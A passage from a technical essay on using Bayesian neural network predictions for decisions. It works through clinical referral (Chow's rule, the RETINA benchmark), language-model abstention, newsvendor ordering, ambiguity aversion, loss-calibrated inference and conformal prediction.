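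$$\sup_{I}\;\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u-v)\,\mathbf{1}\{v\in I\}\big]\Big|$$

where *I* can be any interval of expected utilities. Searching over all intervals removes the need to choose bins. For the two-group model, the largest gap occurs when the interval covers both halves, and it is 0.575 − 0.40 = 0.175 units. Hegazy and colleagues state that their measure puts reliable estimates of utility ahead of optimal decisions, so that users can recognise when they should expect a poor result. They also prove a limited guarantee about actions. If a user proceeds only when the expected utility is above some level, no increasing adjustment of the expected utilities can improve the result by more than twice the utility calibration error.

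A forecaster can meet some of these standards without knowing anything about the individual cases. Kleinberg and colleagues, and Hu and Wu, provide algorithms that make each forecast using only past forecasts and outcomes. Measured by these standards, the algorithms' errors shrink towards zero over time, whatever the outcomes are. Such an algorithm could protect the clinic from misleading probabilities without using any information from the scans.

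These measures are also poorly suited to choosing between models. Schneider and colleagues point out that a guarantee with some tolerance cannot rank two models whose utilities differ by less than that tolerance. Even an exact guarantee can favour the worse model. For example, the constant model has no error under any of the four definitions. The two-group model halves the clinic's losses, yet it has error under every definition except U-calibration.

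## Abstaining and referring cases to a person

So far the clinic has had to act on every forecast itself. Most clinics can pass a doubtful scan to a specialist, and some researchers see deciding when to do so as a natural use for Bayesian neural networks. For example, *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian training to help models answer only when they are confident enough.

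### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong diagnosis costs 1 unit and a right one costs nothing. A referral always costs 0.1, because the specialist charges a fee and never makes a mistake. If *p*<sub>max</sub> is the probability of the most likely diagnosis, the expected loss from accepting that diagnosis is 1 − *p*<sub>max</sub>. The clinic should accept it when

$$1-p_{\max}\le 0.1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_{\max}\ge 0.9$$

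and refer the patient otherwise. With a referral price *c*, the cut-off is 1 − *c*. This is Chow's rule, after Chi-Keung Chow, who studied the problem for character-recognition machines in 1957.

Some authors use rewards instead. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) gives a model 1 point for a right answer, −κ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The expected score from answering is *p* − κ(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above κ/(1 + κ). A κ of 9 gives the same cut-off of 0.9.

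The rule also works for the clinic's original losses, which are 9 units for a missed case and 1 for a needless treatment. The clinic should refer a patient when its best immediate action has a higher expected loss than the referral. If a referral has a loss of 0.5 units, the clinic should refer every patient with a risk between 0.056 and 0.5. Referring the patient at 0.12 to the specialist lowers the expected loss by 0.38 units compared with treating at once. The clinic should treat a patient at 0.6 straight away, although that diagnosis is much less certain than the one at 0.12.

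Referring a case to a person is one more action with a fixed, known loss, so the linearity proof still applies. Disagreement among the sampled networks therefore affects Chow's rule only through the averaged prediction.

### A price or a budget

When a referral carries a loss, the decision to refer depends on the values of the predicted probabilities. Suppose a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 0.10. If a network gives a group of patients a confidence of 0.93, the clinic accepts the diagnoses because the expected loss appears to be 0.07 per patient. If the network is right about only 80% of them, the average loss is 0.20 per patient, compared with 0.10 if the clinic had referred them.

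Many clinics instead have a limit on how many cases they can refer. Suppose a specialist can read 20 of every 100 scans. The expected loss on the other 80 is the sum of their 1 − *p*<sub>max</sub> values, so the clinic minimizes it by referring the 20 scans with the lowest *p*<sub>max</sub>. Any adjustment to the probabilities that keeps the scans in the same order of *p*<sub>max</sub> leads to the same 20 referrals.

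Most experiments on abstention use budgets. They report *coverage*, the share of cases that the model decides itself, and *selective risk*, its average loss on those cases. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) points out that performance on this test depends only on how well the confidence score ranks cases by the model's chance of being correct. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) sets the cut-off from the utility of a correct abstention instead of from a budget, and notes that this produces a different curve.

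The distinction matters for temperature scaling. In a two-class problem with logit *z* and temperature *T*, the scaled confidence is

$$p_{\max}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|/T}}$$

For any positive *T*, this rises with |*z*|, so the order of the patients never changes. Wieczorek and colleagues saw this in a large vision-language model tested on true-or-false statements about images. Temperature scaling cut the model's calibration error from 0.041 to 0.012, but the share of statements the model could judge with at most 1% errors stayed at 41.14%.

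With more than two classes, changing the temperature *T* can change how cases rank by confidence. Suppose the top class in one case has a single serious competitor, with a logit 1 lower, and the top class in another case has five, each with a logit 2 lower. The first case has the higher confidence at *T* = 1 (0.73 against 0.60), but the second has the higher confidence at *T* = 0.5 (0.92 against 0.88).

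In a two-class problem with a fixed budget, a Bayesian network can beat a recalibrated single network only by putting the cases in a better order or by making better predictions on the cases that the clinic keeps. Published curves often mix the two. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a risk of 0.13 at 80% coverage for its new method, against 0.40 and 0.59 for two baselines. With no abstention, the three error rates are 0.21, 0.49 and 0.63. Abstaining on a fifth of the cases lowers the error rate by 0.08 for the new method and by 0.09 and 0.04 for the baselines, so most of the gap comes from better predictions. The paper warns against reading the gap as evidence of better uncertainty estimates.

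### Two cases with the same average

Suppose all the sampled networks give one patient a 0.70 probability of disease. For another patient, half the networks give 0.99 and half give 0.41, so the average is also 0.70. I will call these the agreed case and the disputed case.

Chow's rule treats them alike. The expected loss from diagnosing disease is 0.30 in both, so at a price of 0.1 the clinic refers both patients, and under a budget they tie. The rule assumes, however, that the specialist is equally reliable on both. If the specialist is wrong with probability *e* on a given case, the clinic should refer it when

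$$1-p_{\max} > c+e$$

The specialist's error rate, *e*, may differ between the two cases. If the uncertainty in the agreed case is noise, a specialist who sees only the same scan would also be wrong about 30% of the time, and a referral would have an expected loss of 0.40 instead of 0.30. If the uncertainty in the disputed case is epistemic, a specialist who has seen hundreds of similar scans may be wrong only 5% of the time, and a referral would have an expected loss of 0.15.

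The regret of a diagnosis is how much more often it is wrong than the choice of an ideal reader, who knows which networks are right. If the networks that give 0.99 are right, a diagnosis of disease is wrong 1% of the time and nobody can improve on it. If the networks that give 0.41 are right, it is wrong 59% of the time, while the ideal reader would choose "no disease" and be wrong 41% of the time, a difference of 0.18. The two possibilities are equally likely, so the regret is half of 0.18, or 0.09. When the networks agree, the regret is zero.

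*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) proposes abstaining when this regret exceeds the penalty for doing so. With a penalty of 0.05, the clinic would refer only the disputed case. With a penalty of 0.1, it would refer neither case, even though the networks split evenly on the disputed one. The rule amounts to Chow's rule with the ideal reader as the specialist.

Real specialists may be better or worse than that. A specialist who can also examine the patient or order a blood test may help most in the case where the networks agree. One who has never seen images from a new scanner may not help in the case where they disagree. Disagreement among networks is a good reason to refer only if the specialist's advantage is larger in disputed cases, which a clinic can check by comparing the specialist's errors on agreed and disputed cases.

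*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) recommends reporting regret alongside coverage and risk. Regret is measured against a predictor that knows the true parameters, so researchers can calculate it directly in a simulation but not for real scans.

Other rules penalise disagreement without considering the specialist. Manchingal and colleagues apply the κ/(1 + κ) cut-off to the lowest probability that any of the sampled models gives. With κ = 2, the cut-off is 0.67. Using the averaged prediction, the system would answer in both cases, but using the lowest probability, 0.41, it would abstain in the disputed one. If the average is accurate, abstaining there loses an expected 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1 points. Abstaining is better only if diagnoses in such disputed cases are right less than two thirds of the time.

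### The RETINA benchmark

The best-known test of referral is the RETINA benchmark, which Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The network must use photographs of the retina to separate patients with moderate or worse disease, who should see an eye doctor, from those with mild disease or none.

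The main training set has 35,126 images from the United States, and about a fifth of them show moderate or worse disease. There are two tests of distribution shift:

- **Country shift.** The networks train on the American images and are then tested on 2,929 images from India, which come from different patients and different equipment.
- **Severity shift.** The networks train on 33,545 images with at most moderate disease, and the test includes 3,524 images with more severe disease.

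Band and colleagues tried over 400 hyperparameter configurations and ran each method with at least six random seeds. For each test set, they ranked the patients by total uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain ones as if referring them to a person, and measured performance on the rest.

The benchmark's total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. With two classes, entropy ranks patients by how close their averaged probability is to 0.5, the same order Chow's rule gives when both errors are equally bad. So two patients with the same averaged probability would tie, even if the individual predictions agreed for one and disagreed for the other. The benchmark therefore tests whether averaging produces better probabilities, not whether disagreement adds anything to them.

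The table gives the accuracy in percent on the patients the model did not refer. Each cell gives the result for one model, then for an ensemble of three. In the top row, these are the single network and the deep ensemble.

| Method | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.6 / 90.3 | 95.9 / 97.2 | 86.2 / 87.5 | 87.6 / 92.4 |
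| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9 / 91.6 | 97.4 / 97.8 | 86.8 / 87.6 | 88.1 / 88.0 |
| Function-space variational inference | 89.8 / 90.6 | 96.4 / 97.1 | 87.6 / 88.9 | 90.7 / 91.1 |
| Rank-1 (a distribution over a few multipliers per layer) | 87.7 / 89.3 | 95.3 / 96.9 | 86.2 / 88.3 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| Standard variational inference | 85.7 / 87.8 | 94.5 / 95.4 | 84.1 / 87.0 | 92.1 / 93.7 |
| Radial variational inference | 74.2 / 74.2 | 81.8 / 83.4 | 71.8 / 69.0 | 81.5 / 79.8 |

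On the American images, dropout was the best method, clearly better than a single network but only slightly better than a deep ensemble. When 500 of every 1,000 patients were referred, the single network made about 21 errors on the other 500, the deep ensemble 14 and dropout 13. Three of the other four Bayesian methods did worse than the single network.

The methods ranked differently on the Indian images. Referring half of the patients hardly helped the single network or dropout. Standard variational inference made worse predictions than the single network before referral but gained 8 points from it, so it was much better at choosing which cases to refer. The deep ensemble did about as well, at 92.4%. An ensemble of three variational networks reached 93.7%, a small lead given the 0.9-point margin of error on the deep ensemble's figure.

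A clinic that measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) only for all patients together would have missed how badly the single network performed after referral. The network's AUC was higher on the Indian images (92.2%) than on the American ones (87.4%). But after it referred the 70% of Indian patients it was least certain about, its AUC for the remaining patients fell to 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

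Under the severity shift, dropout reached perfect accuracy on the severe cases at a referral rate of about 50%, nearly 20 percentage points lower than the single network needed. Other variational methods did worse than the single network. But every patient in this test set is ill, so a model that diagnosed everyone with the disease would also have had perfect accuracy.

In *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Rudner, Chen and colleagues concluded from this and earlier studies that existing approximations did worse than non-Bayesian methods in accuracy and uncertainty. The table supports that conclusion for standard variational inference on familiar images, but not for dropout.

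### Which class is the uncertainty about?

Entropy takes no account of which mistake the model might make. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, return to retinal images with a score for each class. They pooled 39,970 photographs from three public collections and trained a variational network to assign one of four grades, of which the upper two need treatment. If μ<sub>k</sub> is the average probability of grade *k* over the sampled networks and σ<sub>k</sub>² is its variance, the score is

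$$C_k=\frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k}$$

The sum of these scores over all grades approximates the mutual information, a common measure of how much the sampled networks disagree. Dividing by μ<sub>k</sub> keeps the scores of rare grades from becoming negligible. Suppose the networks give a rare grade probabilities of 0.01 and 0.11, and a common grade probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. The variance is 0.0025 for both, but the score is 0.021 for the rare grade and 0.0025 for the common one.

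Toure and Stephens compared ten ways of choosing which patients to refer. For each, they took the patients the model kept who needed treatment and measured the share it wrongly put in the lower two grades. The table shows this share when the model keeps 80% of patients, and the area under its curve across all levels of coverage.

| Refer patients with the highest | Missed at 80% coverage | Area |
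|---|---|---|
| *C*<sub>k</sub> for either serious grade | 30.2% | 0.285 |
| Mutual information | 33.9% | 0.436 |
| Entropy | 40.1% | 0.604 |
| Summed variance of the serious grades | 40.9% | 0.650 |
| Uncertainty about the top grade (1 − *p*<sub>max</sub>) | 43.9% | 0.639 |

Here disagreement did help, and Chow's ranking gave the most misses at 80% coverage. But this version of Chow's ranking treats all errors as equally bad, which is wrong when missing a serious case is much worse than a false alarm. The natural alternative to using disagreement is to rank patients by expected loss, counting missed serious cases more heavily and using only the averaged probabilities. None of the ten policies does this, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from disagreement and how much from paying attention to the serious grades. Even the best policy missed three in ten of the serious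 cases it did not refer.

The best policy also depended on the approximation. With Monte Carlo dropout, the area for *C*<sub>k</sub> rose to 0.419, and the best result, 0.197, came from another of the paper's scores, which measures how much the sampled networks shift probability between a safe and a serious grade. The same score was best with a deep ensemble of five, at 0.223. Both areas are lower, and therefore better, than the variational network's 0.285. A clinic would have to choose the score on separate validation data, because choosing the best one on the test set exaggerates its advantage.

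### Abstention by language models

Researchers have also tested Bayesian methods on models that answer questions. These models are too large for a full Bayesian treatment, so many studies use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The Bayesian version of LoRA keeps a distribution over only the adapter's weights.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports accuracy up to 4 points higher than ordinary LoRA on common-sense questions, and *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) reports better accuracy and calibration than both ordinary training and two other Bayesian methods. Better calibration helps someone who has set a price for each referral, but it does not necessarily improve the ranking of cases.

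Manchingal and colleagues measured abstention directly on three language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, Gemma-2-9B, on the 80% of questions it was most confident about. The Laplace posterior is a Gaussian around one trained adapter. The ensemble averages five separately trained adapters. The last row is for the same five adapters, with questions ranked by the lowest probability that any of them gives.

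| Method | Conversation (CoQA) | Trivia with a passage | Trivia without | Science (OpenBookQA) | Science (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no adapter | 79.5% | 71.0% | 73.5% | 97.3% | 94.3% |
| Laplace posterior | 83.5% | 90.0% | 75.5% | 99.3% | 94.0% |
| Ensemble of five adapters | 84.5% | 92.0% | 83.5% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Lowest probability among the five | 85.0% | 91.5% | 84.5% | 99.8% | 95.3% |

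The ensemble beat the Laplace posterior on all five tests. The Laplace posterior is harder to compare with the original model, because the original model did not have the adapters' extra training on question-answering data. A comparison with a single adapter given ordinary fine-tuning would have shown how much of the gain came from the posterior. Using the lowest probability instead of the average changed the result by at most one point.

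Wieczorek and colleagues compare against stronger baselines. They used variational inference on all of the weights to fine-tune models that answer questions about photographs. The table shows results for their largest model. The middle columns give the share of questions it can answer while keeping errors below a limit. The last two give the average score, multiplied by 100, when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 10 or 100.

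| Method | Passes per question | Up to 0.5% errors | Up to 1% errors | Up to 5% errors | Score, cost 10 | Score, cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 21.6 | 32.2 | 63.2 | 45.8 | 17.8 |
| Single network, recalibrated | 1 | 25.1 | 34.5 | 63.3 | 46.4 | 18.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64 | 25.3 | 34.5 | 63.0 | 46.2 | 20.7 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 3 | 26.5 | 37.0 | 66.3 | 48.8 | 19.8 |
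| Variational, average weights only | 1 | 25.3 | 35.4 | 64.8 | 47.4 | 21.3 |
| Variational, 64 samples | 64 | 28.1 | 37.1 | 64.7 | 48.1 | 23.2 |

Variational training beat the single network in every column. It beat the ensemble when the penalty for errors was very high and lost to it when the penalty was lower. Recalibration, which here adjusts each possible answer separately and so can change the ranking, closed about half of the gap between the single network and the variational one at the two strictest limits. Most of the variational model's advantage at the 1% limit remained when it made one pass using only its average weights, so that part came from the training method rather than from averaging predictions.

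The 64-sample version ranks questions by the average probability minus its standard deviation. On this model, this subtraction raised coverage at the 1% limit from 36.0% to 37.1%, which is modest evidence that the average is too high where samples disagree. The same adjustment did not consistently help with dropout.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) let smaller translation models, trained from scratch, abstain when the translations they generated differed too much from one another. With random sampling, the differences among a single model's translations were a useful signal for when to abstain. Combining several models improved the signal, most of all when the models came from separate training runs. With beam search, which looks for the most probable translations, the single-model signal failed completely.

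These studies all apply a cut-off to a score. Another way to test abstention is to offer a language model the answer "Unknown", but *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) finds that this option can make models abstain on problems they can solve.

Disagreement also misses any error that all the sampled models share. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) split a model's avoidable loss into a part that averaging several models removes and a part that remains. In the public model families they studied, a tenfold increase in size reduced the removable part by 24% to 37% and the shared part by roughly 42% to 53%, so ensembles of larger models reveal a larger fraction of the avoidable error. But models that share most of their training disagree much less, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues see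 as a limitation of LoRA ensembles and of posteriors around a single solution. If five adapters inherit the same error from the frozen model, all five can be confident and wrong, and a system that refers cases by disagreement will not send the question to a person.

### What referral curves leave out

A referral curve measures only the cases that the model keeps, as if the others cost nothing. The clinic's average loss also includes the referred patients:

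$$L(\tau)=(1-\tau)\,r(\tau)+\tau\,(c+e)$$

Here τ is the share of patients referred, *r*(τ) is the model's error rate on patients who are not referred, *c* is the loss assigned to each referral and *e* is the specialist's error rate on the referred cases. The RETINA results for American patients give the following losses per 1,000 patients when *c* = 0.1 and the specialist is never wrong.

| Method | None referred | 50% referred | 70% referred |
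|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 114 | 71 | 81 |
| Deep ensemble | 97 | 64 | 76 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91 | 63 | 76 |

All three methods are most accurate on the kept patients when 70% are referred, but the total loss is higher than when 50% are referred. If the specialist is wrong about 5% of the referred patients, referring 70% is worse than referring nobody with any of the methods. Referring half is still worthwhile, but with dropout it saves only 3 units per 1,000 patients, compared with 28 when the specialist is always right.

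We cannot estimate the specialist's error rate from RETINA. The labels used as correct answers are one expert's grades, and Band and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are wrong. The referred cases are also the hardest ones for the model, so a specialist's average accuracy on ordinary patients may be a poor estimate of their accuracy on these cases.

Specialists' workload is also a problem, because it can rise sharply when the patients change. Band and colleagues suggest using the curve to find how many referrals a clinic needs to reach a target accuracy, but this works only while new patients resemble those used to plot the curve. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passages that their conversation questions depended on, their models went from answering 31–48% of the questions to answering 4–8%. Abstaining was the right response, but a clinic whose model reacted the same way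 would have to find specialists for over 90% of its cases if it used a fixed cut-off. If it referred a fixed number of cases instead, the specialists' workload would stay the same, but the clinic would have to act on most of the unreliable predictions.

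## Choices with unequal costs or rare large losses

The clinic has so far chosen among a few fixed actions: treat, don't treat or refer. Many decision makers choose an amount instead, such as how much stock to order. The best amount can then differ between two forecasts with the same average.

### Ordering stock

If the loss is the squared error, the best amount is the mean of the predictive distribution, and the spread does not matter. Now suppose a pharmacy orders vaccine doses for next week. Each dose left over costs 1 unit and each dose it runs short costs 9. One more dose costs 1 if demand is no higher than the current order, and saves 9 if demand is higher. If *F*(*a*) is the probability that demand is at most *a*, the extra dose is worthwhile as long as

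$$9\,(1-F(a))>F(a)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad F(a)<0.9$$

The best order is therefore the 90th percentile of demand. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. The table shows what happens when the forecast has a mean of 100 and normally distributed errors.

| Standard deviation | Best order | Expected cost of best order | Expected cost of ordering 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 112.8 | 17.5 | 39.9 |
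| 20 | 125.6 | 35.1 | 79.8 |

Underestimating or overestimating the standard deviation raises the expected cost. Ordering 112.8 when the true standard deviation is 20 raises it from 35.1 to 44.4, and ordering 125.6 when the true standard deviation is 10 raises it from 17.5 to 25.8.

A Bayesian neural network can change this order without changing the mean forecast. Suppose every sampled network predicts a standard deviation of 10, but their predicted means vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 17.3. The variances add up to 100 + 300 = 400, so the averaged forecast has a standard deviation of 20 and the pharmacy orders 125.6. With a single network that predicts a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, it would order 112.8. If the averaged forecast is right, the larger order lowers the expected cost by 9.3 units a week. The pharmacy could save the same amount by using past weeks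 to correct the spread of a single network's forecasts, unless the sampled networks disagree more about some weeks than others.

The pharmacy has to average the sampled networks' forecasts before choosing an order, rather than average the networks' best orders. Each network's best order is 12.8 above its own mean, so the average of those orders is only 112.8.

The best action depends on the loss. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, list several examples:

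| Loss | Best action |
|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean |
| Absolute error | Median |
| Tilted (errors in one direction cost more per unit) | A percentile |
| LinEx, e<sup>c(a−y)</sup> − *c*(*a* − *y*) − 1 | −(1/*c*) ln E[e<sup>−cy</sup>] |

The LinEx loss suits rare disasters because it grows exponentially in one direction and almost linearly in the other. With *c* = −0.05, a shortage of 100 doses has a loss of 142, and a surplus of 100 has a loss of 4. For normal errors, the best order is the mean plus 0.025 times the variance. If the mean is 100, the best order is 102.5 for a standard deviation of 10 and 110 for a standard deviation of 20. Doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the safety margin, whereas under the tilted loss the margin only doubles.

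### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion

Risk aversion is a dislike of bad outcomes, while ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing which probabilities are right. Only accounting for ambiguity aversion requires the predictions of the individual networks.

Suppose two investments each pay 100 or nothing. Every sampled network gives investment A a 50% chance of success, while half the networks give investment B a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%. A risk-averse investor who values a payoff by its square root gets an expected utility of 5 from either one, and so is indifferent between A, B and a certain payment of 25. Risk aversion changes the utility of each outcome, but the linearity proof holds for any utility function, so the investor needs only the averaged distribution.

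An ambiguity-averse investor prefers A. The economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a formula for this preference in 2005, which *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) applies to learning from data. For a Bayesian neural network it becomes

$$V(a)=\int \phi\Big(\sum_y p(y\mid x,w)\,u(a,y)\Big)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

The sum is the expected utility of action *a* under one weight setting. The function φ transforms it before the formula averages over the weights. If φ is a straight line, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave (it flattens out as it rises), an action loses value when its expected utility varies across weight settings.

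Let success have a utility of 1 and failure 0, and let φ be the square root. Investment A has the value √0.5 = 0.71, and B has (√0.9 + √0.1)/2 = 0.63. Since √0.4 is also 0.63, this investor values B the same as a known 40% chance of success. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) explains that a concave φ produces ambiguity aversion in the same way as a concave utility function produces risk aversion. With extreme ambiguity aversion, the decision maker judges each action by the least favourable model.

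Ambiguity aversion can also change the clinic's decision. Suppose 80% of the sampled networks give a patient a risk of 0.02 and 20% give 0.35. The average risk is 0.086, so the Bayes action is not to treat. An ambiguity-averse clinic might square each network's expected loss before averaging. It would then get 0.85 for treating and 2.01 for not treating, so it would treat. If the posterior is right, treating raises the expected loss from 0.77 to 0.91 units.

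People who maximise expected utility object that the average already includes the disagreement between networks, so a further penalty counts it twice. They can also show that the preference is unstable. An ambiguity-averse investor places the same low value on a bet that B succeeds and a bet that B fails. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives a 50% chance of winning whichever networks are right, so the investor prefers to toss. Once the coin has landed, the investor holds one of the two bets and wants to toss again.

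The best argument for the formula is that a large network's posterior is too unreliable for its average to be treated like a known probability. That is a good reason for caution, but the formula computes its own average from the same posterior, and it cannot penalise an error that all the sampled networks share. I would want evidence from patients with known outcomes before accepting the extra 0.14 units. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), which studies agents trained to be sensitive to ambiguity, notes that some regard this sensitivity as a shortcoming. It also notes that learning turns ambiguity into risk, so whether an agent is sensitive to ambiguity matters most when data are scarce.

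A related problem arises when people judge an action by a percentile of its results instead of the mean. According to *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026), evaluating an action under each model and averaging the evaluations is generally not equivalent to evaluating it once under the averaged model, unless the evaluation is linear in the probabilities, as an expected loss is. The pharmacy's 90th percentile is an example, since averaging the networks' own orders gave too small an order.

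### Fitting the posterior with the loss in view

An exact posterior would work equally well for every loss function, but an approximation may be accurate in most places and inaccurate where the decision is close. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani made this argument in 2011, using the example of a temperature sensor that warns of engine failure, where accuracy matters most near the critical temperature. Their remedy, *loss-calibrated inference*, takes the loss function into account when fitting the approximation.

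Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied it to networks with Monte Carlo dropout. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run each training example through the network several times with different units dropped out.
2. Use the predictions and a table of utilities *u* to find the label *h* with the highest expected utility.
3. Draw a new dropout pattern and adjust the weights to reduce the loss below.

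$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i,\hat w_i)+\lVert w\rVert^2-\sum_i\log\sum_c u(h_i,c)\,p(c\mid x_i,\hat w_i)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary dropout loss. The last term rewards weights under which the chosen label has a high expected utility. Only the first term uses the true labels, so a network can also improve the last term by becoming more confident in its own choices.

The largest experiment used CamVid, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, with 367 training and 233 test images. The network labels every pixel, and the utilities favour cars, pedestrians and cyclists. A correct label has a utility of 0.8, a false alarm for one of these three classes has 0.4, and other errors have 0 or 0.2. All three networks used dropout sampling.

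| Training method | Utility, most probable label | Utility, label with highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.619 | 0.676 |
| More weight on important classes | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Loss-calibrated | 0.652 | 0.685 |

Cobb and colleagues did give the baselines the cost-aware rule, and the right-hand column shows the effect. Switching the ordinary network to that rule adds 0.057. Loss calibration adds another 0.009, or 0.003 compared with class weighting. Loss calibration made more difference to the important classes. Overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.28 to 0.39 for cars and from 0.06 to 0.13 for pedestrians.

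The utilities in the table need some caution because the ordinary network's utility is lower than its accuracy implies. An accuracy of 81.1% should give a utility of at least 0.811 × 0.8 = 0.649, but the network's utility is 0.619. The accuracy figure may leave out some pixels, or the utility may be an expected value computed from the network's predicted probabilities instead of the utility it achieved.

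Cobb and colleagues also trained small networks on 2,500 handwritten digits, using a utility function that gave wrong answers of 3 or 8 more utility than other errors. With correct training labels, all the methods did about equally well. When half of the training labels were random, loss calibration did best and class weighting did worse than ordinary training. Cobb and colleagues explain that giving a class more weight also gives its wrong labels more weight, and the network then overfits them.

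There was no single network without sampling in these comparisons, so they show nothing about the value of averaging over weights.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues extended the method to choices of an amount. They tested it by predicting how often 1,000 people listened to 100 musical artists, with a Bayesian model simpler than a neural network. Loss calibration reduced the test loss by 1% to 4% for squared and tilted losses, compared with standard variational inference followed by the best action for each loss. Training took about ten times as long. They also found that adding a constant to every utility weakens the calibration, and eventually removes it as the constant grows. Users therefore have to choose this constant, even though it never changes which action is best.

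The benefit of loss calibration may also disappear with enough data. *Asymptotic Consistency of Loss-Calibrated Variational Bayes* (2019) proves that decisions from both loss-calibrated and ordinary variational inference approach the optimal ones as data accumulate, and illustrates this with the newsvendor problem.

### Correcting the predictions after training

A clinic that uses loss-calibrated training has to retrain its network whenever its costs change. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, also find it unappealing that a change in preferences should alter a posterior, which is supposed to describe beliefs. They leave the posterior alone and correct its predictions:

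1. Train a Bayesian neural network by any method.
2. Train one "student" network to imitate its averaged predictions *S*, so that later steps need no sampling.
3. Collect inputs, which need no labels.
4. On these inputs, train another network *q* to minimise the expected loss of its best action *c*, divided by the largest possible loss *M*, plus a penalty for moving away from *S*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{\ell(c,y)}{M}\right]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,S)$$

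5. Use *q* to choose actions, with one pass per input.

For a given action, the solution is *q*(*y*) ∝ *S*(*y*) e<sup>−ℓ(c,y)/M</sup>. With the clinic's losses, a predicted probability of 0.12 becomes 0.13 and one of 0.08 becomes 0.03. Both move away from the threshold of 0.1, which reinforces the action the clinic would already have taken. If *q* starts from the original predictions and fits every input exactly, the correction never changes a treat-or-not decision of this kind. Any gain must come from *q* being unable to fit every input exactly, or from what it learns from the extra inputs.

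The first experiment used 100 artificial training points, with a loss of 1 for a missed positive case and 0.1 for a false alarm. The correction reduced the average loss from 0.019 to 0.016 with variational inference, from 0.018 to 0.017 with stochastic-gradient sampling, and from 0.021 to 0.018 with a Laplace approximation. For the last two methods, the reported standard deviation of the difference is larger than the difference.

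Vadera and colleagues then gave random labels to between 30% and 70% of the training examples in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). The loss was 0.7 for wrongly choosing one of two favoured classes and 1 for any other error. If the most probable class is not favoured and has a probability of 0.5, choosing a favoured class has a lower expected loss when that class's probability exceeds 0.29. The correction had the lowest loss at moderate levels of corruption. At low levels it matched loss-calibrated sampling and was only slightly better than uncorrected sampling. At the highest levels, all methods did badly.

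These comparisons also included single networks, with and without class weighting. The paper defines the cost-aware rule for Bayesian predictions but does not state whether the single networks also used it. If they instead chose the most probable class, part of the gap between them and the corrected network comes from the rule.

On CamVid, the corrected network did better than the baselines on the important classes. It needed only one pass per image, so it takes the same amount of computation to run as a single network.

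### Quantile regression

The pharmacy doesn't need a Bayesian method to find a 90th percentile. It can train a single network to output the order directly, using its own costs as the training loss:

$$\ell(a,y)=\begin{cases}9\,(y-a)&\text{if demand } y \text{ exceeds the order } a\\ a-y&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This method, called quantile regression, works because the 90th percentile minimises the expected value of this loss, as in the newsvendor calculation. The network doesn't estimate a full distribution, so the method doesn't require normally distributed errors.

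A network trained to predict a single quantile has two disadvantages compared with a predictive distribution. First, if the cost of running short falls from 9 to 4, the best order becomes the 80th percentile, and the pharmacy needs a new network unless it has already trained one for several percentiles. Second, the network's output doesn't show whether its training data included few weeks like the coming one. Averaging over weights could widen the forecast in such weeks, if networks drawn from the posterior make different predictions for them.

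### Conformal prediction

A trained network's 90th percentile may cover much less than 90% of new weeks. Conformal prediction corrects this with past cases that the network did not train on. Romano, Patterson and Candès combined it with quantile regression in 2019. A one-sided version for the pharmacy has four steps:

1. Set aside 99 past weeks.
2. For each, subtract the network's order from the actual demand to get the shortfall, which is negative if doses were left over.
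3. Sort the 99 shortfalls from lowest to highest and take the 90th.
4. Add this number to every future order.

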